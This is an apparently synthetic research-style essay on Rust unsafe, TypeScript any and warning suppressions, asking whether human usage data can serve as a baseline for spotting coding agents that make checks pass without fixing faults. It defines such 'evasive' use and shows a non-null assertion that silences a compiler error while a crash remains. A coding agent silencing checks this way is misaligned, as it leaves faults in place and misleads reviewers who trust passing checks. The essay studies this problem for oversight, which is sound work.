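# What human use of Rust unsafe, TypeScript any and warning suppressions can show about evasion by coding agents

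## Escape hatches and what counts as evasion

Programmers use checkers, tools that automatically reject or flag code, to catch mistakes before the code runs. Compilers reject code that breaks the rules of a language, type checkers flag places where a value could be of the wrong kind, linters flag lines that look like bugs or break a house style, and proof verifiers reject mathematical proofs with gaps in them. Most checkers have an escape hatch, a feature that lets an author exempt code from a check. Rust, a language for systems programming, has the keyword `unsafe`. TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, has the type `any`. Linters usually accept a comment that silences a warning.

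People use escape hatches often and mostly for defensible reasons. Coding agents are AI systems that edit code, run tools and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. They use escape hatches too, and sometimes this makes a check pass without solving the underlying problem. Whether the long record of human use can serve as a standard for judging agents depends on what "evasion" means and how much of it is visible in the code.

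### What a passing check is worth

Code checkers use static analysis, which means they examine a program's text without running it. A checker is sound for a given fault if every program it accepts is free of that fault. Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, no procedure can decide, for every program, a non-trivial question about what the program does when it runs. So a sound checker that always gives an answer must reject some programs that don't have the fault.

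Rust's designers decided that it is better for the compiler to "reject some valid programs than to accept some invalid programs", as the *Unsafe Rust* chapter of the Rust Book, the language's standard textbook, puts it. Many other tool builders give up soundness for speed and fewer false positives, which are warnings about faults the code does not have. The manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) describes unsoundness as an engineering choice that is ubiquitous in practical tools for analysing whole programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* measured the unsoundness of one such tool, the .NET analyser Clousot. In code from six open-source projects, Clousot analysed 33% of the methods soundly. In the others it relied on unsound assumptions, and actual runs broke those assumptions in 2% to 26% of the methods. A tool like this can miss real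 faults as well as report false ones, so a clean result means less than it does from Rust's compiler, and an author who switches the tool off loses less assurance.

In either case, programmers need a means of bypassing the checks. Some code deals with things the language's checkers can't examine, such as hardware or a C library called through a foreign function interface (FFI), the boundary where code in one language calls code in another. Other code could be written in a form the checker accepts, but it would run slower. *The unsafe keyword*, a page in the Rust reference manual, gives the example of a doubly linked list, which safe code can represent only with extra bookkeeping at run time. With linters, the problem is the number of warnings. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* that teams commonly run linters as part of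 every build, so a warning that nobody means to act on comes back each time.

### Three escape hatches

**Rust's `unsafe`.** Rust's compiler guarantees memory safety: a program that it accepts, and that contains no faulty unsafe code, never touches memory it has no right to. The component known as the borrow checker enforces the central rule, which is that while one reference can change a piece of data, no other reference to the same data may be in use. Suppose a function cuts a list in two and returns a changeable reference to each part. The parts don't overlap, so nothing can go wrong. The compiler rejects the function anyway, because it treats the two references as two loans of the same list and does not compare the index ranges. The Rust Book's solution is an unsafe block, a region in which a few operations the compiler cannot verify are allowed. In condensed form:

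```rust
use std::slice::from_raw_parts_mut;

fn cut(list: &mut [i32], mid: usize) -> (&mut [i32], &mut [i32]) {
    assert!(mid <= list.len());
    let rest = list.len() - mid;
    let start = list.as_mut_ptr();
    // SAFETY: both parts lie inside `list` and do not overlap.
    unsafe {
        (from_raw_parts_mut(start, mid), from_raw_parts_mut(start.add(mid), rest))
    }
}
```

The Rust Book counts five such operations:

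- following a raw pointer, which is a memory address without a reference's guarantees;
- calling a function marked unsafe, as the sample does with `from_raw_parts_mut` and `add`;
- reading or changing a mutable global variable;
- implementing an unsafe trait, an interface whose promises the compiler cannot check;
- reading a field of a union, where several types share the same memory.

The reference manual's own list, in Rust's *Unsafety*, is somewhat longer and includes declaring functions from another language.

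All other checks stay on, including the borrow checker, though programmers sometimes describe `unsafe` as turning it off. Klabnik's *You can't turn off the borrow checker in Rust* treats that description as a misconception. If the compiler rejects the way a program holds a read-only and a changeable reference to one variable, it still rejects the same lines inside an unsafe block.

The standard of correctness also stays the same. Rust's *Behavior considered undefined* forbids operations to which the language gives no meaning, both inside and outside unsafe blocks. The `unsafe` keyword only makes the programmer, rather than the compiler, responsible for preventing them. Unsafe code is sound if no safe code that calls it can trigger such an operation. In the sample, the `assert!` line ensures this. Without it, the unsafe block would look the same, but a call with a midpoint past the end of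 the list could give the caller access to memory that belongs to something else.

**TypeScript's `any` and assertions.** TypeScript has several hatches, and they take fewer keystrokes:

```ts
const reply: any = { id: 7 };
reply.send();                      // compiles, then fails when run

const total = document.getElementById("total") as HTMLInputElement;

function label(width?: number) {
  return width!.toFixed(1);        // compiles, fails if width is missing
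}
```

Once a value has type `any`, the compiler stops checking what code does with it. TypeScript's *Everyday Types* explains that every property read from such a value also has type `any`, and that the compiler lets a programmer assign the value to a variable declared as a number. Unlike an unsafe block, whose edges a reviewer can see, `any` follows the value through the code.

The keyword `as` makes a type assertion. Here the author knows that the page element called "total" is an input box, which the compiler cannot verify. The compiler rejects assertions between types that have too little in common, but an author can bypass this check by making two assertions in a row, first to `any` and then to the type wanted.

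The exclamation mark in the last function is a non-null assertion. It removes `null` and `undefined`, JavaScript's two markers for an absent value, from a type. The TypeScript 2.0 release notes describe it as a tool for places where the type checker cannot conclude that a value is present. The compiler deletes both kinds of assertion from the JavaScript it produces, so neither is checked when the program runs.

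**Suppressions.** A suppression is a comment or annotation that tells a checker not to report a warning at that place. Hu and colleagues take an example from `tqdm`, an open-source Python project that uses the linter Pylint:

```python
class stdout(object):
    # pylint: disable=function-redefined
```

The class reuses the name of an existing object, and Pylint would warn about this if the comment weren't there. The warning is accurate, but the maintainers kept the class and silenced it. ESLint, the usual linter for JavaScript, has similar comments, and `@ts-ignore` suppresses errors from the TypeScript compiler.

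Hu and colleagues define both a warning and a suppression as a triple of file, line and kind. Neither triple records whether the warning was right or why the author silenced it. Pylint's *Messages control* describes suppressions that cover one line, the next line, a block or a whole function. A wide suppression can hide warnings about code that somebody writes later. A suppression is called useless if it hides no warning in the current code, for instance because a developer fixed the underlying problem and forgot to remove the comment. Pylint can report useless suppressions, but according to *useless-suppression / I0021* that check is off by default.

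### Legitimate and evasive use

Using an escape hatch is legitimate when the code is right but the checker cannot verify it, as with the list-cutting function. It is also legitimate when the code's owners accept the exception, as the maintainers of the `stdout` class did when they decided to keep the reused name. Using one is evasive when the task was to remove a fault and the escape hatch makes the check pass with the fault still there.

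Whether an escape hatch counts as evasion depends partly on the task. Suppose a team is moving a large JavaScript codebase to TypeScript and wants it to compile by Friday, with the type errors silenced for now and repaired over the following months. A developer who fills the code with `any` has done what the team asked. If the team had asked for the type errors to be repaired, the same edits would be evasive wherever they hid a real fault.

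The definition rests on the state of the code and the wording of the task because both can be inspected, at least in principle. It leaves out intent because a diff, which shows the lines a change removes and adds, looks the same whether the author checked every caller of a function, guessed, or knew that the code would crash. People also dispute whether an AI system has intentions in the relevant sense at all.

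In *TypeScript Type Narrowing Over Assertions*, the developer brandonwie describes reviewing a pull request, a set of code changes proposed for merging. A colleague had put a non-null assertion on a field, with a comment saying that the database query guaranteed a value. Somebody had recently rewritten the query, and it no longer did. The assertion was an honest mistake. Nothing in the account suggests that the colleague's task was to remove this fault, so the definition does not class the assertion as evasive use.

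Now suppose the colleague had been trying to fix reported crashes from that same field, and had relied on the outdated guarantee in good faith. The patch would then count as evasive use, because the check passes and the crash remains. The label applies to the patch whether its author was deceitful, careless or unlucky. Telling those apart takes other evidence, such as a log of which files a coding agent opened before it wrote the assertion.

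Whether a use is disclosed is also separate from whether it is legitimate. A correct unsafe block is legitimate even without a comment. If the task was to stop a crash, an assertion with the note "still crashes for customers without a last name" is evasive despite the disclosure. The note gives the owners a chance to accept the exception, and the use becomes legitimate if they do. Several communities have made such notes customary or compulsory. The newer text of Rust's textbook describes the custom of starting a comment with SAFETY and explaining how an unsafe operation meets its conditions. Under Google's TypeScript style guide, programmers should write the reason for an assertion beside it unless the reason is obvious.

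Linters can enforce the form of the note, such as its length, but they can't check whether the reason it gives is true. With the recommended settings, typescript-eslint's *ban-ts-comment* rule for TypeScript code reports every `@ts-ignore` and allows the related `@ts-expect-error` only with a description of at least three characters. The strict settings raise the minimum to ten.

### One function, three patches

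A small TypeScript function prints name badges. The type marks the last name as optional with a question mark, and with strict null checking on, the compiler objects:

```ts
type Guest = { first: string; last?: string };

function badge(g: Guest) {
  return g.last.toUpperCase();     // error: 'g.last' is possibly 'undefined'
}
```

The task is to remove the fault behind the error.

Patch one adds a guard, so that the function prints the first name when there is no last name:

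```ts
return g.last !== undefined ? g.last.toUpperCase() : g.first.toUpperCase();
```

The compiler accepts this without an exemption, and the function no longer crashes on a missing last name. But a guard also determines what happens when the value is absent, and that behavior may be wrong. The safe alternative in Deno's *no-non-null-assertion*, a lint rule against the exclamation mark, substitutes `false` for a missing property, which is harmless in some programs but a silent bug in others.

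Patch two adds one character:

```diff
-  return g.last.toUpperCase();
+  return g.last!.toUpperCase();
```

If every caller in the codebase supplies a last name, perhaps because the registration form requires one, then the error was a false positive, the code was correct before the patch, and the use of the escape hatch is legitimate. The style guide that Chromium hosts allows for a similar case, where generated code declares every field as possibly absent even though the server is known to always fill in some of them.

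Patch three is the same diff. This time one of the callers passes a guest with only a first name:

```ts
badge({ first: "Plato" });
```

The call compiles because the type permits it, but the program crashes when it reaches the badge. The use is evasive because it lets the code pass the check without fixing the fault.

The compiler removes the exclamation mark, so the JavaScript it produces for `badge` is the same with or without the non-null assertion. The assertion therefore can't fix anything, and any existing fault remains unless the same patch also changes the callers. The main question is whether there was a fault, which depends on other files, the registration form, or the data the server sends.

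Whether an assertion is legitimate can also change while the line stays the same. If somebody later makes the last name optional on the form, the legitimate assertion in patch two starts causing crashes, as happened to brandonwie's colleague. Rust programmers would have objected earlier, because their standard of soundness requires a safe function to hold up against every possible safe caller, and the assertion in patch two is good only for today's callers.

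A reviewer can sometimes find out with little effort. Deleting the question mark from `last?: string` makes the last name required, and the compiler then lists the callers that might omit it. An empty list is decent evidence of a legitimate use. This check fails where another team owns the type, or where the guest arrives from a server as a value of type `any`, because the compiler then has nothing to compare. It also requires a working copy of the whole project, which someone reading only the diff does not have.

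Anyone judging thousands of patches will look mostly at text. The human baseline is the measured frequency, form and reasons for escape-hatch use in code written by people. It could help only if something in it varies with facts such as whether the callers supply a last name. Which measured features of human use vary with such facts?

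## How people use unsafe in Rust

Rust programmers usually publish open-source code as packages called crates in a central registry, crates.io. Researchers can download nearly the whole registry and count the uses of `unsafe`. These counts give a good picture of what human-written unsafe code looks like, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it is correct.

### How many crates contain it

Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020), in *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, compiled 15,097 crates, about 81% of those in the registry in September 2018. Of these, 29.4% contained the `unsafe` keyword at least once. The share was 52.5% among the 473 most downloaded crates, which Evans and colleagues attributed to performance work and to crates that connect Rust with C libraries.

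*How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues, 2020) found the `unsafe` keyword in 7,507 of 31,867 crates from January 2020. *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*, an article from the Rust Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, gives a count for May 2024.

| Count | Date | Crates in the sample | Crates with their own `unsafe` | Inherited use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | September 2018 | 15,097 that compiled | 29.4% | 38% have none, but depend on crates that do |
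| Astrauskas and colleagues | January 2020 | 31,867 that compiled | 23.6% | no figure |
| Rust Foundation | May 2024 | about 127,000 with significant code | 19.11% (24,362) | 34.35% call directly into a crate that uses it |

The number of crates with unsafe code grew more than fivefold between the 2018 sample, which had about 4,400 (29.4%), and 2024. Their share fell because the registry grew faster still. Astrauskas and colleagues suggest that many of the newer crates are applications, which need unsafe code less, and that a community campaign to remove it may have helped lower the share. Evans and colleagues followed the most downloaded crates for ten months, and 82% had the same number of unsafe blocks at the end as at the start.

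Some of the difference comes from the studies' methods. The two academic teams dropped every crate that did not compile. Astrauskas and colleagues also counted each separately compiled part of a package, so a package with a library and a command-line program could be counted twice.

A crate can also run unsafe code that somebody else wrote. To trace this, Evans and colleagues started from every function with an unsafe block and marked its callers, then the callers' callers, as "possibly unsafe". Where they could not tell which function a call would reach, they computed the result both ways. Between 46% and 55% of crates had at least one possibly unsafe function, even though the analysis treated Rust's standard library as safe. Counting all unsafe code in a crate's dependencies gives a higher number, since a crate can include a library and never call its unsafe parts. By that count, only 27%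 of crates had no unsafe code in themselves or their dependencies. (The table behind this figure implies that 35% of crates had unsafe code of their own, not 29.4%, so its figures are approximate.) Astrauskas and colleagues point out that such tracing cannot distinguish a careful library from a careless one, because it marks the callers of both as possibly unsafe.

Counts of unsafe blocks, unlike counts of crates that use unsafe, also depend on coding style. *Crustify* (2026) compares git2-rs, an established Rust interface to the C library libgit2, with one that AI agents wrote under a rule of one unsafe operation per block. The agents' version has about twice as many unsafe blocks (2,097 against 1,004), but they span 17% fewer lines in total.

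### What the unsafe code does

Rust requires the `unsafe` keyword for a fixed list of operations, and Astrauskas and colleagues recorded which of these operations each function used. Of the functions with unsafe code, 89.76% called an unsafe function, 10.30% dereferenced a raw pointer and 5.76% used a mutable global variable. The figures overlap because one function can do several of these things.

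The figure of nearly 90% is less informative than it looks. A call to an unsafe function might ask a C library to open a window, or skip a bounds check in an inner loop, or tell the compiler to treat the bytes of one type as another. Astrauskas and colleagues therefore also searched for traces of the purpose behind the code:

- **Foreign functions.** Of all unsafe function definitions, 44.6% are bindings to functions in another language. They sit in only 5.0% of crates.
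- **Transmute.** The function `transmute` reinterprets a value as a different type, much as a double assertion does in TypeScript. It or its close relative appears in 8.9% of unsafe blocks and 4.5% of crates.
- **Skipped checks.** Functions with "unchecked" in their name, which by convention leave out a run-time check for speed, account for 5.9% of unsafe calls in unsafe blocks.

The share of unsafe Rust code that exists to interoperate with other languages depends on what is counted. Astrauskas and colleagues conclude that interoperability is by far the most common purpose of unsafe code, and the Rust Foundation also attributes most uses to it. But Evans and colleagues found that only 22.5% of calls to unsafe functions went to C, while 65% went to other Rust functions. Both can be true because a binding crate can declare thousands of foreign functions that few programs call. An unsafe Rust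 function may also be a thin wrapper around C code.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to judging whether the unsafe code was necessary. *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (McCormack, Dougan and colleagues, 2024) reports that they manually reviewed 5,946 unsafe blocks from 140 prominent libraries and classed an operation as necessary only if a safe alternative was impossible. Most raw pointer operations and unsafe calls met that standard because they dealt with foreign libraries. Where a safe alternative existed, the programmers had either wanted speed or not known about the alternative. Under this strict standard, `UnsafeCell`, a type that permits changes through a shared reference, counts as unnecessary because a safe type does the same job with checks at run time. A program that would run too slowly with those checks may still need the unsafe version.

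### Why people reach for it

McCormack and colleagues interviewed 19 Rust developers in 2023 and then surveyed 160 more. Survey respondents could give several reasons for using unsafe: 77% said they knew of no safe alternative, 47% that unsafe code was faster or used less memory, and 18% that it was easier. Evans and colleagues had asked a similar question on Reddit and received 20 answers: 55% cited performance, 40% found safe Rust too restrictive, and 25% found the safe version too verbose or complicated.

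Another 10% in that survey, only two people, needed `unsafe` to make their code compile. This is the answer closest to evasion, but their code may have been correct in a way the compiler could not verify, like the function that splits a list in two.

Höltervennhoff, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 developers about how they decide whether to use `unsafe` (*I wouldn’t want my unsafe code to run my pacemaker*). They found most participants through unsafe code committed to well-known projects on GitHub. All but one participant had used `unsafe` to call code written in other languages, and 18 said they avoided it or used it only when they had to. Some admitted using it to save effort.

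Developers don't always check whether these reasons hold. Of McCormack and colleagues' survey respondents who had seen no alternative to unsafe code, 65% were certain at least most of the time that a safe version was impossible, but only 14% were always certain. One interviewee said "there's probably a better way that I just don't know about yet". Of the respondents who used unsafe code for performance, 46% measured the gain at least most of the time.

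One case from the interviews shows that an unsafe use can be both convenient and correct. A developer was using a Rust wrapper around a C font library. The wrapper's types gave each font object a short lifetime, although the objects lasted as long as the program. To avoid restructuring the program to fit the types, the developer transmuted the objects to a type with an unlimited lifetime. This use is legitimate if the developer was right about the library, but a reader of the diff sees only a call to `transmute`.

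### Safe interfaces and SAFETY comments

The usual advice to Rust programmers is to encapsulate unsafe code by putting it behind a safe interface, as in the list-cutting function. An author who can't guarantee safety for every caller is supposed to mark the function itself as unsafe and document the conditions for calling it. Callers must then write their own unsafe block and take responsibility for meeting those conditions.

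Encapsulation usually involves more code than the block:

```rust
pub struct Stack { items: [u8; 16], len: usize }

impl Stack {
    pub fn top(&self) -> Option<u8> {
        if self.len == 0 { return None; }
        // SAFETY: `len` is never larger than 16.
        Some(unsafe { *self.items.get_unchecked(self.len - 1) })
    }

    pub fn set_len(&mut self, n: usize) { self.len = n; }
}
```

The one-line unsafe block skips the check that an index lies inside the array, and the comment above it states the right condition. But `set_len`, which contains no unsafe operation, lets any caller set the length to 1,000, and `top` then reads past the end of the array. A reviewer who wants to know whether the block is sound therefore has to read every function that can change `len`. The author could add a check to `set_len` or mark it unsafe. Rust's vector type marks its equivalent function unsafe,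 as Evans and colleagues note.

By developers' own account, safe interfaces around unsafe code are the norm. In the interviews by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 22 of 26 developers mentioned them, and 88% of McCormack and colleagues' survey respondents had written one. The community rewards this practice. One library author told McCormack and colleagues that nobody wants to use crates with a lot of unsafe code. Six of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' interviewees recalled a backlash against a web framework's extensive unsafe code, after which its developer left open source.

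Sixteen of the same 26 developers write SAFETY comments, which state why an unsafe block is sound. Some leave them out where the code seems trivial, and one writes them last and sometimes forgets. Clippy, Rust's standard linter, has a rule that reports unsafe blocks without a SAFETY comment. Only three interviewees mentioned compulsory comments or an explicit policy on interfaces. The registry surveys by Evans et al. and Astrauskas et al. did not count SAFETY comments, so they don't show how much human unsafe code comes with a stated reason.

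To write a good safety comment, a programmer must know what conditions the unsafe function requires, and the documentation does not always give them. Cui and Xu's *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (2023) sorted the requirements of 416 unsafe functions in Rust's standard library into 19 kinds and found the descriptions inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. Their follow-up, *Fearless Unsafe* (2024), extended the list to 22 kinds and used it to classify the causes of 419 published Rust vulnerabilities. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025) reports corrected documentation for 27 standard-library functions and proposes a fixed vocabulary of safety tags. With these tags, a tool could at least check whether a comment addresses every listed condition.

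### How people convince themselves, and how often they are wrong

Developers mostly check unsafe code by reading it. In a small survey by Evans and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they read it carefully until they were convinced it was correct, 55% added run-time checks and half wrote extra tests. Sixteen of the developers interviewed by Höltervennhoff and colleagues tried to list and enforce every condition the code depended on. Others relied on experience. One developer justified a design to McCormack and colleagues by saying that people do the same thing in C++ all the time.

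The main tool for checking unsafe code is Miri, an interpreter that runs a Rust program and reports many kinds of undefined behavior. Of McCormack and colleagues' respondents, 61% had used it, but most of those were put off by its slowness or missing features, especially its poor support for foreign functions. As a result, calls to foreign functions, the most common kind of unsafe code, get the weakest checking. Eight of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' interviewees tested unsafe code less than safe code, often because it interacted with hardware or another language.

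Among McCormack and colleagues' respondents who had put a safe interface around unsafe code, 23% were always certain that Rust's types met all of the unsafe code's requirements. Three of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' interviewees knew that their code could cause undefined behavior, and one had chosen to ignore this for now. Ten believed that `unsafe` turns off some or all of the compiler's checks, the misconception that Klabnik wrote against. Most interviewees with better and worse understanding alike were cautious, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues saw no clear difference in how the two groups wrote unsafe code, so tidy unsafe code may be poor evidence that its author understood it.

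None of these studies measured what share of human-written unsafe blocks is unsound, but bug searches give a lower bound. *UnsafeChecker* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an analyser for unsafe code behind safe interfaces. The analyser was run on crates from the registry and found 114 previously unknown bugs in 83 crates, of which maintainers have confirmed 45 and fixed 27. It does not cover foreign functions or data races, and it found 36 of the 53 known bugs in a benchmark.

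One example comes from `emap`, a crate that provides a map from numbers to values. To list the keys in use, it copies out the contents of each slot with a one-line unsafe block, just to check whether the slot is occupied. If the entry is a string, the copy points to the same text as the original. When the copy goes out of scope, Rust frees that text, and the map still points to the freed memory. The block's size and position don't reveal the bug, and the programmer who calls the function writes only safe code.

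The results are worse where Rust meets C. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, had AI agents audit 19 widely used crates, including the interfaces to OpenSSL and SQLite. They confirmed 213 bugs that cause undefined behavior, or about eleven per crate. The audits also turned up 33 cases of unsafe functions with incomplete documented conditions. One bug was in `ssh2`, a Rust interface to a C library for secure remote connections:

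```rust
let methods: &str = session.auth_methods("ada")?;
session.auth_methods("ada")?;    // the C library frees the earlier text
println!("{methods}");           // reads freed memory
```

The first result points into a buffer that the C library frees on the next call. The Rust types don't express this, so the compiler accepts the program.

Such counts can overstate or understate the risk. Momeu and Sen chose crates of a kind prone to these bugs, so their rate does not apply to the whole registry. An unsound function is also a defect even if no existing program misuses it, which is consistent with the fact that none of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' interviewees had suffered a severe security incident. Six of them did describe security-relevant bugs that were found only after release, and one bug in unsafe code had survived for a year or two. Maintainers have also fixed only 24 of the 78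 findings that Momeu and Sen reported, and an audit finds only some of the bugs present.

Capable people working in the open, with no apparent wish to bypass a check, still write unsound code in popular libraries, so an unsound block from a coding agent is not by itself a sign of evasion.

### Small, simple and contained?

Astrauskas and colleagues found partial support for what they call the Rust hypothesis, that programmers use unsafe code sparingly, keep it straightforward and hide it behind safe interfaces.

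Most unsafe blocks are small. Astrauskas and colleagues counted statements in the compiler's intermediate code, because formatting affects that count less than it affects a count of lines. The median block has 10 statements, and three-quarters of blocks have 21 or fewer. A block that calls an empty function twice has 12. Another 78 blocks have between 2,000 and 21,306 statements, and scripts or macros generated most of them.

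The claim that programmers use unsafe sparingly is harder to defend. In 92.3% of all crates, unsafe code makes up at most a tenth of the statements, but this figure includes crates with no unsafe code, which are the large majority. In about a quarter of the crates that have some, unsafe code makes up at least 20% of the statements.

Unsafe functions appear better contained when examined crate by crate than in the overall total. Of all unsafe functions, 88.0% are public, but a few enormous crates supply a large part of that total, so Astrauskas and colleagues also looked at individual crates. Of the crates that declare unsafe functions, 34.7% make none of them public and 43.8% make all of them public. The second group consists largely of interfaces to C libraries, graphics systems and microcontrollers, which exist to expose such functions. Excluding these interfaces leaves 10,148 of the group's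 274,434 unsafe functions.

This measures what programmers intended, since callers may still be able to reach a private function through a faulty safe one. `emap` and `ssh2` both hide their unsafe code, but callers can still trigger the bug in each through safe functions. McCormack and colleagues cite a study of 433 Rust vulnerabilities in which the affected components were more likely than others to contain unsafe code, but the great majority of the vulnerabilities affected safe functions.

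Developers of operating systems and of just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program runs, told McCormack and colleagues that unsafe code was everywhere in their projects and that nobody could understand a piece of it in isolation. *Tock* (2026), an account of an operating system written in Rust, describes a kernel that grew a great deal over a decade while its number of unsafe blocks stayed steady. But its developers kept finding new ways to use `unsafe` in the parts that allowed it, and many of those uses are now hard to reason about and remove.

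The typical unsafe block that people write in ordinary Rust code is therefore small, simple and contained. This description does not hold for bindings and low-level systems, and it does not imply that the code is correct.

### Features for a baseline

The purpose of unsafe code is the most promising feature to compare, because it is related to whether the code was needed. Calling a C library requires `unsafe` however well the program is written. Calling an unchecked function is more questionable, since the standard library often has a checked version. An evaluator can also try to remove the unsafe code. In one audit, Momeu and Sen's agents produced 28 patches that each replaced unnecessary unsafe code and still passed the crate's tests. Such a patch shows that the unsafe code was avoidable, but that code may still have been sound.

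The size of unsafe blocks is best totaled per function, so that an author who writes ten one-line blocks doesn't look worse than one who writes a single ten-line block. Generated code needs its own category, or a handful of crates will distort the averages.

To assess containment, a tool can record whether the function around the block is public and whether it is marked unsafe. But 36.1% of unsafe functions contain only safe code, and when Astrauskas and colleagues inspected some of these, most seemed to have been marked by accident or by a code generator. A run-time check before the block, like the `assert!` in the list-cutting function, is a better clue. Of McCormack and colleagues' respondents who wrote safe interfaces, 58% said they included such checks at least most of the time.

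A tool can also record whether an `unsafe` block has a comment giving a reason for it. But the comment in the `Stack` example is false, and a reader can tell only by reading `set_len`.

A crate's position in the dependency tree affects both which crates it should be compared with and how much harm a mistake in it can do. An agent that writes `unsafe` in half of its crates would match the rate among the most downloaded libraries but far exceed the rate across the whole registry. People who build on those crates will probably not check the unsafe code, since 88% of McCormack and colleagues' respondents audited the unsafe code in their dependencies only sometimes or never.

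## How people use any in TypeScript

Because `any` follows a value through the code, an error that it hides can surface far from the line where somebody wrote it.

### How one any spreads

Under the rules in TypeScript's *Type Compatibility*, code can use a value of type `any` wherever it needs some other type, except `never`, the type for values that cannot occur. One annotation can silence errors in code that has only precise types:

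```ts
function readSettings(text: string): any {
  return JSON.parse(text);
}
function show(p: number) { return p.toFixed(0); }

const settings = readSettings('{"prot": 8080}');  // misspelled "port"
const port: number = settings.port;               // accepted, but undefined
show(port);                                       // accepted, then crashes
```

The compiler accepts `settings.port` as a number because `settings` has type `any`. It then treats `port` like any other number, and the crash happens inside `show`. In a real project `show` might be in another file, and its author might never have seen `readSettings`.

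TypeScript gained a safer alternative, `unknown`, in version 3.0. A variable of this type can also hold anything, but the compiler won't let code read its properties or call it until a check has established what it is. If `readSettings` returns `unknown`, the line that reads `settings.port` no longer compiles, and the programmer has to write something like this:

```ts
if (typeof settings === "object" && settings !== null
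    && "port" in settings && typeof settings.port === "number") {
  show(settings.port);
}
```

With the misspelled file, the condition is false and `show` never runs. But the programmer can skip the check with an assertion, `(settings as { port: number }).port`, and the program then crashes as before. A team that bans `any` may get the same faults through assertions, and a count of `any` would miss them.

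Such a count also misses values that have type `any` even though nobody wrote the word. `JSON.parse` returns `any`, as typescript-eslint's *Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript* points out, so deleting `: any` from `readSettings` would change nothing. A function parameter without a type usually defaults to `any` too, unless the project turns on the compiler option `noImplicitAny`, which makes this an error.

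Programmers often misjudge where `any` applies. *Dynamic Program Slices Change How Developers Diagnose Gradual Run-Time Type Errors* (2025) describes a screening test in which developers judged statements about the types in a short program. Of 30 complete submissions, 15 had problems with the subtleties of `any`. The participants saw plain text, without the types that a code editor would have shown. Someone reviewing a diff in a web browser often has only plain text too.

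### Does more any go with worse code?

*To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) contains the most detailed measurement of `any` in human code. It compares 299 JavaScript and 305 TypeScript applications from GitHub, totaling 16 million lines of code.

To choose the projects, Bogner and Merkel listed GitHub repositories created between 2012, when TypeScript appeared, and mid-2021. Each needed more than five stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and at least 60% of its code in its main language. A script then processed the repositories from most to least popular, discarding those that looked like libraries, frameworks or tools, had no closed bug reports in English, or had 30 or fewer commits. Bogner and Merkel examined the remaining candidates by hand. The script processed most of the TypeScript repositories but only the most popular 15% or so of the JavaScript ones, so the two samples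 are not strictly comparable.

To measure the use of `any`, Bogner and Merkel replaced each TypeScript project's ESLint configuration with a single rule, `no-explicit-any`, and divided the number of reports by the lines of code. The rule found 79,735 uses. The median project had 7.2 per thousand lines, the mean was 10.3 and the maximum was 106. The rule reports only `any` that somebody wrote out, so it misses the result of `JSON.parse`, non-null assertions, and assertions to a specific type. The count may also leave out some uses that programmers had deliberately excused with comments that silence the rule, since Bogner and Merkel describe replacing only the configuration.

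They then compared the density of `any` with four measures of quality, two of them from the code analyser SonarQube. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the projects in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | JavaScript mean | TypeScript mean | Correlation with `any` density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells (signs of poor maintainability) per 1,000 lines | 25.5 | 13.4 | 0.26 |
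| Cognitive complexity (how hard code is to follow) per 1,000 lines | 322 | 90 | 0.19 |
| Share of commits whose message mentions a bug fix | 12.6% | 20.6% | −0.04, not significant |
| Days from a bug report to its last comment | 31.9 | 33.0 | 0.17 |

Projects with more `any` tended to have more code smells, more complex code and slower bug resolution, but all three correlations were weak. Even for code smells, a project's rank by `any` use explained only about 7% of the variation in its rank by code smells. The share of bug-fix commits was unrelated to `any`. Bogner and Merkel concluded that programmers need not avoid `any` at all costs.

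The lack of a link between `any` and bugs may be because type checking catches only some bugs. Bogner and Merkel cite Gao and colleagues, who found that TypeScript would have prevented 60 of 400 JavaScript bugs, or 15%. If the other 85% have nothing to do with types, a difference in the use of `any` would change the total number of bugs only a little. The measure of bugs is also crude, because it depends on how people word their commit messages.

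The correlations that did appear do not necessarily mean that `any` makes code worse. A team in a hurry may write both more `any` and more tangled code, and precise types are harder to write for tangled code. Bogner and Merkel could not control for the developers' experience.

A correlation across projects is even weaker evidence about a single `any`. Suppose one application has 300 harmless uses of `any` in its test code, and another of the same size has only one, on a payment amount that is sometimes missing. The second application crashes even though it uses `any` far less. To estimate how likely a given `any` is to hide a fault, researchers would have to examine individual uses and find out what values reached them.

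The densities still usefully describe human code, because the sample predates coding agents. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) reports newer figures. In a sample of 269 human pull requests that involved types, people added `any` an average of 0.24 times per pull request, compared with 2.16 for coding agents. A mean of 0.24 implies that at least three-quarters of the human pull requests added none.

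### Why people write it

What we know about why people use `any` comes mostly from documentation and programmers' own accounts. McCormack and colleagues asked developers why they used `unsafe` in Rust, but neither Bogner and Merkel nor Lee and colleagues asked developers why they used `any`.

**Gradual migration from JavaScript.** TypeScript's official *Do's and Don'ts* advises against `any` except while migrating a project from JavaScript. A defense of `any` on the programming blog oida.dev points out that a large JavaScript codebase contains a lot of unwritten knowledge about its data, which is tedious to write out as types all at once. Some of the old code also has to change before precise types fit. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (2023) discusses a program that uses the same variable for two loops, although one of them requires it to be a string.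 Declaring the variable as `any` makes the code compile, but using two variables is the better solution. If the JavaScript worked before, this `any` doesn't hide a bug.

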